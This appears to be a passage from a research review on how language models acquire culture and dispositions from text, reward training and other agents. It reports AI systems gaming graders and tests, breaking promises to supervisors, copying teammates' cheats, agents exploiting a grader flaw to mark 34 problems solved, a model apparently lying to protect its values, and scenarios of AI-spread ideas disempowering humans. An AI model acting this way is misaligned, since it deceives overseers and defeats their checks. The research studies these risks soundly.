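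Training each base model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers trained only one for each condition and could not measure how much the results would vary by chance. They also note that choosing between two described actions is much simpler than acting as an agent, and that their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning used for the strongest models.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

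Other researchers have changed the training text more radically by leaving out everything written after a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) proposes using date-limited models to study the human mind. The two papers describe several such models in other languages.

| Model | Parameters | Cut-off date | Training text |
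|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Between 1913 and 1946, depending on the version | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion tokens |

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1913 would be cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* warns that this does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events. For example, a modern model playing a diplomat in 1913 might make the diplomat unusually worried about an assassination in the Balkans.

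The cut-offs seem to work. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces TypewriterLM, compared the probabilities that different models assigned to 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The models with historical cut-offs assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-off than to earlier ones. The date made comparatively little difference for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model of similar size.

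This result is about knowledge, and a model could lack all knowledge of the last century without having the values of 1913. To study values, researchers could ask each version of Ranke-4B the same questions, such as whether married women should have jobs, and see whether the answers change with the cut-off date. If they did, the training text would be the likely cause. The answers would still not represent the whole population, because the people who wrote books and newspaper articles in 1913 were better educated than most.

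Post-training a historical model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern views, if the responses it is trained on were written by modern people or chatbots. The developers of TypewriterLM avoided this by taking the responses from historical documents. Since post-training also passes on culture, behaviour that appears only after post-training may still have come from people.

### Human ideas of the self

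Human writing also gives language models ideas about what they are. *The Artificial Self*, a March 2026 paper by Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that models adopt human ideas of selfhood that fit them badly. A person has one body and a single stream of experience, and nobody else can read their thoughts directly. A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and its developers can copy it, pause it, and inspect and change its internal workings.

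Because of these differences, a response that makes sense for a person may not make sense for a chatbot. Suppose a man suspects a caller is trying to trick him into revealing a password. He can say so, and from then on both of them know he is on his guard. A chatbot that copies this response helps the user improve the trick, because the user can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach, and the chatbot will have no memory of the first attempt.

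It is also unclear whether a chatbot's "I" refers to the present conversation, the model's parameters, the persona, or a family of models that share a name. Replacing the parameters with a newer version looks like death if the model identifies with them, but more like growing older if it identifies with the persona or the family. *The Artificial Self* reports experiments in which telling a model what counts as its self could change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

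The experiments are good evidence that descriptions of the self affect what models do, but they don't show that a model has a settled idea of itself when nobody supplies one. Kulveit and his colleagues describe the identities of present models as incoherent and easily changed.

### What a model says about its inner life

Because language models learn from human writing, their statements about their feelings are hard to interpret. Models sometimes mention physical actions they cannot have taken, or claim to have made a hidden choice when they have made none. Several companies' chatbots have said they were ChatGPT, a reasonable guess given their training text. *The Artificial Self* also describes an experiment in which a model appeared to lie to protect its values. Transcripts of the experiment ended up in the training text of later models, and early versions of those models produced details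 from the fictional scenario as if they were real.

Suppose a chatbot says it is afraid of being deleted. People have written a great deal about the fear of death, and quite a lot about computers that fear being switched off. If a model trained on this writing would claim to be afraid in 90% of conversations whether or not it felt anything, the claim is not evidence either way. A denial is no more informative if post-training taught the model to deny having feelings.

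A small experiment shows how easily such statements can change. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a two-billion-parameter model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer during reinforcement learning. Zhong ran this training 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. Before the training, the model always denied being conscious or having feelings. Afterwards, many versions claimed one or the other, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Many versions had also started answering "yes" to almost any question, which explains some of the claims. Since all the versions shared the same pretraining, the differences between them came from the later training.

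Kulveit and his colleagues do not conclude that all such statements are empty. They compare a model to a child who scrapes a knee and looks at an adult before deciding whether to cry. The child's distress is real even though the adult's reaction helped produce it. They add that the analogy is imperfect, because nobody seriously doubts that children have experiences.

A model's statements about itself can help predict its behaviour even if they don't accurately report its experience. A model that describes shutdown as death may be more likely to resist it, whatever it feels, if anything. To learn about a model's experience, researchers would at least need to check whether its statements stay the same when the person asking holds different assumptions. In one experiment in *The Artificial Self*, a model's description of its own nature could shift with the other speaker's assumptions, even when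 the conversation was about something else.

### What reward training adds

Reinforcement learning can give a model dispositions that pretraining alone would not have produced. One possibility is reward-seeking, which is hard to detect because a model that aims to get a high score from its grader can behave in training just like one that aims to do what its developers intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If beliefs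 about the grader did not affect the model's behaviour, the first copy should break the promise no more often than the second.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
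| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues ran 14 coding tests using harmless preferences about programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Later versions of the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the stage of training made comparatively little difference. This suggests that the change is specific to graders, and that the later versions did not simply absorb the documents better.

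The researchers also examined gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model anyone can download. A version that had learned to cheat on tests during training responded much more strongly to what it believed about the grader. The average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Text and reward both contributed to these results. The model learned from the invented documents what the grader would reward, much as models learn from ordinary training text that AI systems have graders. Reinforcement learning affected how much the model acted on that information. The same documents had a much larger effect when the model read them after more reinforcement learning.

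Reinforcement learning does not always do this. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, including how they were trained, so the results can both be right.

Variety in training is one possible reason for the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours general strategies such as reward-seeking. To test whether this explains the results for o3 and Olmo, researchers would have to train copies of one model on narrower and broader sets of tasks.

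### When habit and reward conflict

Redwood Research compares selection by reward to Bayesian updating, with pretraining supplying the prior. Reward can overcome even a strong starting preference. Suppose one answer in 1,000 shows a certain habit, and answers with the habit score 10% higher than the rest. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores, the habit will appear in half of all answers after 73 rounds. If the habit were a thousand times rarer at the start, appearing in one answer in a million, this would take 145 rounds, only about twice as many. *Physics of RL* finds, in a simplified model, that sufficiently varied training can also make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very unlikely at first.

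However, a very rare habit may never appear, in which case reward can't strengthen it. A habit that occurs in one answer in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested a conflict of this kind in a game. The training text gave models the habit of using a key, which usually worked, but sometimes the evidence favoured switching to a hammer. Reinforcement learning generally moved the models towards whichever choice was better, even though most successful games involved the key. When the text showed a switch in one of every 23 decisions, nine out of ten runs in one set-up learned to switch, and training closed 83% of the gap between the models and the best possible play. When switches were rarer in the text, reinforcement learning strengthened the key habit and did more harm than good.

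The game also shows that the calculation is limited because it treats each habit separately. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during training, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points because what it had learned elsewhere carried over.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning selects among strategies in the pretraining data, and can match different strategies to different problems. In its experiments, this selection sometimes mattered more than any improvement in the strategies themselves. Human culture can therefore limit, through the pretraining data, which strategies are available to reinforcement learning, even where the reward determines which ones the model ends up using.

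Pretraining should have the most lasting influence where reward does not favour one behaviour over another. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by Geodesic, which also ran the experiment on AI documents, argues that in such cases the strategies a model tries first can determine what it learns, because early success makes the model use them more often.

Good early training data may offer little protection when later training pushes a model in a different direction. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to misbehave in many situations.

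The broken promises are an example of reward conflicting with a value that most human cultures share. Human writing generally approves of keeping promises, but the late version of o3 broke its promise nearly 87% of the time, even before it read the invented documents. This version had not received safety training, so the figure does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But it suggests that a model can learn from the writing of millions of people that promises matter and still break one to finish a task.

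## Do artificial agents form traditions of their own?

Language models get their habits from human writing and from rewards in training. Once they are at work as agents, they can also pick up habits from one another. A shared habit among AI agents counts as a tradition if it meets three conditions:

- agents acquire it from other agents;
- it continues after newcomers have replaced the original members;
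- the agents' shared training had not already settled it.

The last condition is the hardest to check. A thousand copies of one chatbot may all open with the same greeting because they have the same parameters, without any of them having learned it from another. A better sign of a tradition is that several groups of identical agents settle on different habits, as identical populations do in the conformity model. Replacing members of a group is easier with agents than with people. An agent usually remembers only its current conversation and any saved notes, so a fresh copy with an empty memory is a newcomer.

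### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. The agents in each group were copies of the same model. A program repeatedly paired two of them at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw the results of its last five turns but was not told that it belonged to a group.

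Each group came to agree on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 and groups that chose from 26 letters also reached agreement. Different runs of the same model could end with different letters, so training did not completely determine the outcome.

Training did affect which option was likely to win, in a way that tests of single agents would miss. In one version, agents based on the model Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M. With an empty memory, they picked M 50.8% of the time. But after an agent had failed to match its partner twice, playing M and then Q, it next chose M 85% of the time. An agent that had failed twice by playing Q and then M next chose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences add up over many turns, and M won more often.

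Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested what share of a group had to be stubborn agents to overturn an established letter. It ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In an earlier, similar experiment with people, it was about 25%. Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents switched from Q to M without any stubborn agents.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the models may simply be repeating their training data, since social scientists have published a great deal about games like this one. When given a description of the game, most of the 14 models tested identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Barrie and Törnberg add that the program favoured a letter that had just produced a match.

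Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that, from each model's perspective, it was playing against one opponent. If every pair had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have held on to different letters, making it harder for the group to agree. They also point out that the published research does not indicate which letter should win.

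This is a good reply about the choice of letter. The tendency to coordinate may well come from human writing, but people also bring a general wish to be understood to any new convention. It is less certain whether the letters would survive a change of members, because the main experiments did not gradually replace agents with newcomers. Judging by the published figures for Llama 3.1, newcomers would probably conform. After one turn in a group that always used M, a newcomer would choose M about 97% of the time, and the equivalent figure for Q is more than 99%. The convention also outlasts every agent's memory of how it began, because each agent remembers only five turns.

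These letters are therefore the clearest case of a small tradition among artificial agents. They are about as simple as a tradition can be, and no letter works better than another.

### Retelling a text

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studied richer material. A model received a text written by a person and passed its own version to a fresh copy of itself, and so on for 50 steps. The experiment used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. It ran five chains for each combination, 1,800 in total.

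Perez and colleagues measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each text was. They then looked for attractors, the forms towards which texts drift, by fitting a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial one. Suppose the final length is 600 characters plus 0.4 times the initial length. A text of 2,000 characters will then have 1,400 at the end of the chain. If a second chain starts from that result, it will end at 1,160, and further chains will bring the length closer to the attractor, 1,000 characters. The attractor's strength is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 means that the original length is preserved and 1 means that it has no influence on the final length.

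Toxicity fell quickly towards zero, and its attractors were stronger than those for the other three properties. Attractors were also stronger when the instruction left more freedom. Their positions varied between models, with GPT-3.5 tending to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini to lengthen them. Results from a single retelling could be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than those of a small Llama 3 model after the first step, but much more toxic after nine.

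A strong attractor is evidence against a tradition. If toxic and polite texts all end up equally polite, the result depends on the model and very little on what earlier agents wrote. Chains of Bayesian samplers behave similarly, since they end at the prior. Perez and colleagues avoid saying that language models have priors in the human sense, but their chains also mainly show what the copies of the model have in common. The original text had more lasting influence when the experimenters asked agents to rephrase it, but they had also told those agents to preserve its meaning.

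History can have more influence on invented languages. *Searching for Structure* (2024) started with random words for coloured shapes and had each generation of models learn part of the previous generation's language. In one published example, words for two shapes end in *-pepi* and words for three end in *-pitite*. The models had read millions of sentences in languages with regular endings, so their preference for regularity is unsurprising, but it does not explain why the ending for three was *-pitite*.

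### Cheating learned from teammates

Human traditions often concern what is allowed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents learn from teammates that they can break a rule. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could report the faulty test, submit code that failed it, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test required.

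Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. A third of them cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

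Seeing a teammate get away with cheating had a much larger effect, but it faded when the task or the agent changed.

| Situation | Cheated after seeing an accepted cheat | Cheated in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | 94% | 4% |
| New problem, same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| New problem, fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

Agents in the first comparison group had seen only honest work, and those in the other two started with an empty record. With 168 agents in each group, the seven-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

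Agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, and that any cheat, accepted or not, shows a method that works. Both probably matter, because agents copied accepted cheats more often but also copied many rejected ones. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

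Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one agent planted in each network always cheated. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

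Cheating in these experiments meets the first condition for a tradition, because agents learned it from other agents. It largely fails the second, because it did not persist when the networks were given a new problem or when a new agent arrived. Training also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The cheating Vaid observed is better described as a fad, though it could do a lot of damage before it passed.

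A habit may last longer if agents record it where others will look. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. They had solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the program that graded their answers. Knowledge of the flaw spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. A new agent with access to the library could have learned to exploit the flaw even if the original 100 had gone.

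Cases outside controlled experiments are harder to interpret, because agents that join others in cheating may already have been looking for a way to do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about one group of agents that shared exploits on a message board.

### Ideas that survive a memory wipe

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing replacement. They designed messages that encouraged agents to adopt an idea, such as a love of whales or a belief in the dominance of one country, and pass it on. Agents talked briefly in pairs, then lost all memory of the conversation and kept only their files. Each agent that had adopted the idea then met a newcomer.

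Some ideas survived ten such steps, but many changed. One message began as a claim that agents depended on American technology. After several retellings, all that remained was a claim that they depended on their computer's operating system. Another began as a call for AI rights but lost the part about rights. The ideas often blended with the helpful character described in the agents' standard instructions. This pattern fits Sperber's account, since the agents were rebuilding the messages from what they already had.

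Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with a task were less susceptible than idle ones. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the danger is real but currently limited.

The experiment shows that an idea can outlast the memory of every agent that carries it. But people had selected these messages for their ability to spread, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often such ideas would arise among agents by themselves.

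### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to have founded Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans, and written manifestos against humanity. If agents had done this without help, Moltbook would be much better evidence for artificial traditions than any laboratory game.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that people were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. Agents on the site normally become active at regular intervals of four hours or more, so Li took regular posting as a sign that an agent was acting by itself and irregular posting as a sign that its owner was directing it. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% looked autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six widely noticed phenomena that Li traced had started with a clearly autonomous agent.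 A security breach revealed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

The timing method is indirect. An agent might post irregularly for technical reasons, and Li found no link between timing and other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, so relying on the exact percentages would be unwise. But the conclusion that people steered a lot of what happened on Moltbook does not depend on those percentages, because even an agent that posts on schedule has an owner who chose its model and could write its personality.

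Researchers disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reports that they responded to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for the gradual convergence expected in a human society and found that the agents differed starkly from that pattern. Both could be right if agents adjust to the page they are reading but retain little from it. Li's evidence on conversations also suggests this. The distinctive features of a thread faded by half in less than one reply, and almost 94% of comments were direct replies to a post rather than to another comment.

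Resemblance to human communities would not settle whether agents form traditions either. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed about 185,000 active agents and found many statistical patterns typical of people online. But language models are trained on a great many online discussions and can reproduce their patterns without forming a community. According to *The Moltbook Files* (2026), other research has found that agents drift from the roles their owners gave them towards behaviour typical of their training data, and also towards whatever gets upvotes. One would expect the drift towards training data if the agents shared an attractor. Upvotes could produce something more like a tradition if different communities rewarded different things and newcomers learned to do what their community rewarded.

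### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Even short-lived habits among agents matter if they hurt people, and Jan Kulveit thinks culture passing between AIs could eventually harm people on a very large scale. His argument in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* starts with a prophecy from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy more believable. People killed about 400,000 cattle, and within a year or so about 40,000 people had starved. Many survivors had to ask the colonists for help.

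Nobody seems to believe the prophecy today. Kulveit compares it to a disease that kills its victims too quickly to spread. Suppose each person who holds a mild version of a belief converts two others a year for ten years, making 20 converts. Each person who holds an extreme version converts five a year, but the belief ruins them after two years, so they make only ten. The mild version will spread further. Kulveit concludes that harm to believers has always limited how bad a lasting belief could be for them. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls this limit a "weak but real guardrail".

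The limit disappears when a disease lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, because killing the second species does not endanger its spread. Kulveit thinks the same could happen with ideas that pass mainly between AIs. In the example above, if AIs made all the converts and humans only suffered the consequences, the extreme version would no longer lose its advantage after two years. He thinks successful ideas are more likely to lead people to spend their resources on spreading them than to starve themselves, which he does not expect.

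A small loop of this kind has already occurred. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, an idea taken from an old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AIs were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. The case fits the concept of machine culture, in which machines help to pass culture on, but it depended on a person who found the mistake funny. Kulveit's argument requires ideas that can spread without such people. Anthropic considers it plausible that interactions between agents will eventually outnumber those that involve humans.

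### Replies to Kulveit

Several readers of Kulveit's essay questioned the example. The Xhosa survived as a people and now number more than nine million, so the belief ruined a community without wiping it out. People may also have abandoned the belief because anyone could check its prediction, and the ancestors did not rise. People can drop a belief because it has failed, even if it has not killed them. AIs could do this too, if they looked at the results and cared about them.

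Another reader objected that ideas that no longer depend on humans would be indifferent to them rather than hostile. This is correct, because if harming humans does not affect how an idea spreads, selection will not favour harmful ideas over harmless ones. But it will not weed out the harmful ones either, so people could still be hurt. Kulveit notes that the worst ideologies to have lasted direct their harm at outsiders. Colonial ideas, for example, could flourish in Britain whatever they did to the Xhosa.

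People also still have some control over the AIs that would carry these ideas. They maintain the hardware, choose the training data and can delete an agent's memory. While they do, they may replace AIs that an idea has made harmful to people. The argument is most worrying for a future where people have given up much of this control.

Tom Davidson, who wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks people could limit harmful culture by choosing what to consume. He accepts that an ideology in favour of human extinction could survive more easily in a world with advanced AI, because the groups promoting it would not have to die for it. But he expects it to be unpopular, because humans have strong instincts against dying. He also believes humans will own great wealth and will prefer AIs that are good for them, so even ideas that pass only between AIs will spread less if people can see that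 the results are bad.

Kulveit answers that Davidson treats people's goals as fixed, when culture helps set them. Wealth does not protect people from strange beliefs, and changing someone's goals does not require superhuman persuasion. Kulveit gives the example of the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped convince many people to devote their careers and wealth to helping others. Kulveit expects advanced AIs to be at least as good at developing such ideas.

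The Xhosa case supports Kulveit on one point. The people who killed their cattle had the same instinct to survive as everyone else, but it led them to kill the cattle because they falsely believed they would end up with better herds. Davidson's argument therefore depends heavily on his condition that people can see when the results are bad. They may be able to, especially if they have honest AI advisers. One reader compared the danger to social media, which already spreads ideas largely regardless of how they affect the people who hold them. He thought mild versions of Kulveit's scenario were likely and catastrophic ones unlikely, as long as people had such advisers.

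Kulveit adds that losing control in this way would probably feel fine, since people would also learn from the culture why it was a good thing. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, because neither contentment nor alarm would count against it. Sahoo proposes measuring how much of what people read and watch is mainly the work of humans, and how often humans decide what reaches an audience. A sharp fall in these figures would show that AIs had taken over much of the making and selecting of culture. Researchers would still need other evidence, such as changes in health, wealth or freedom, to tell whether people were worse off.
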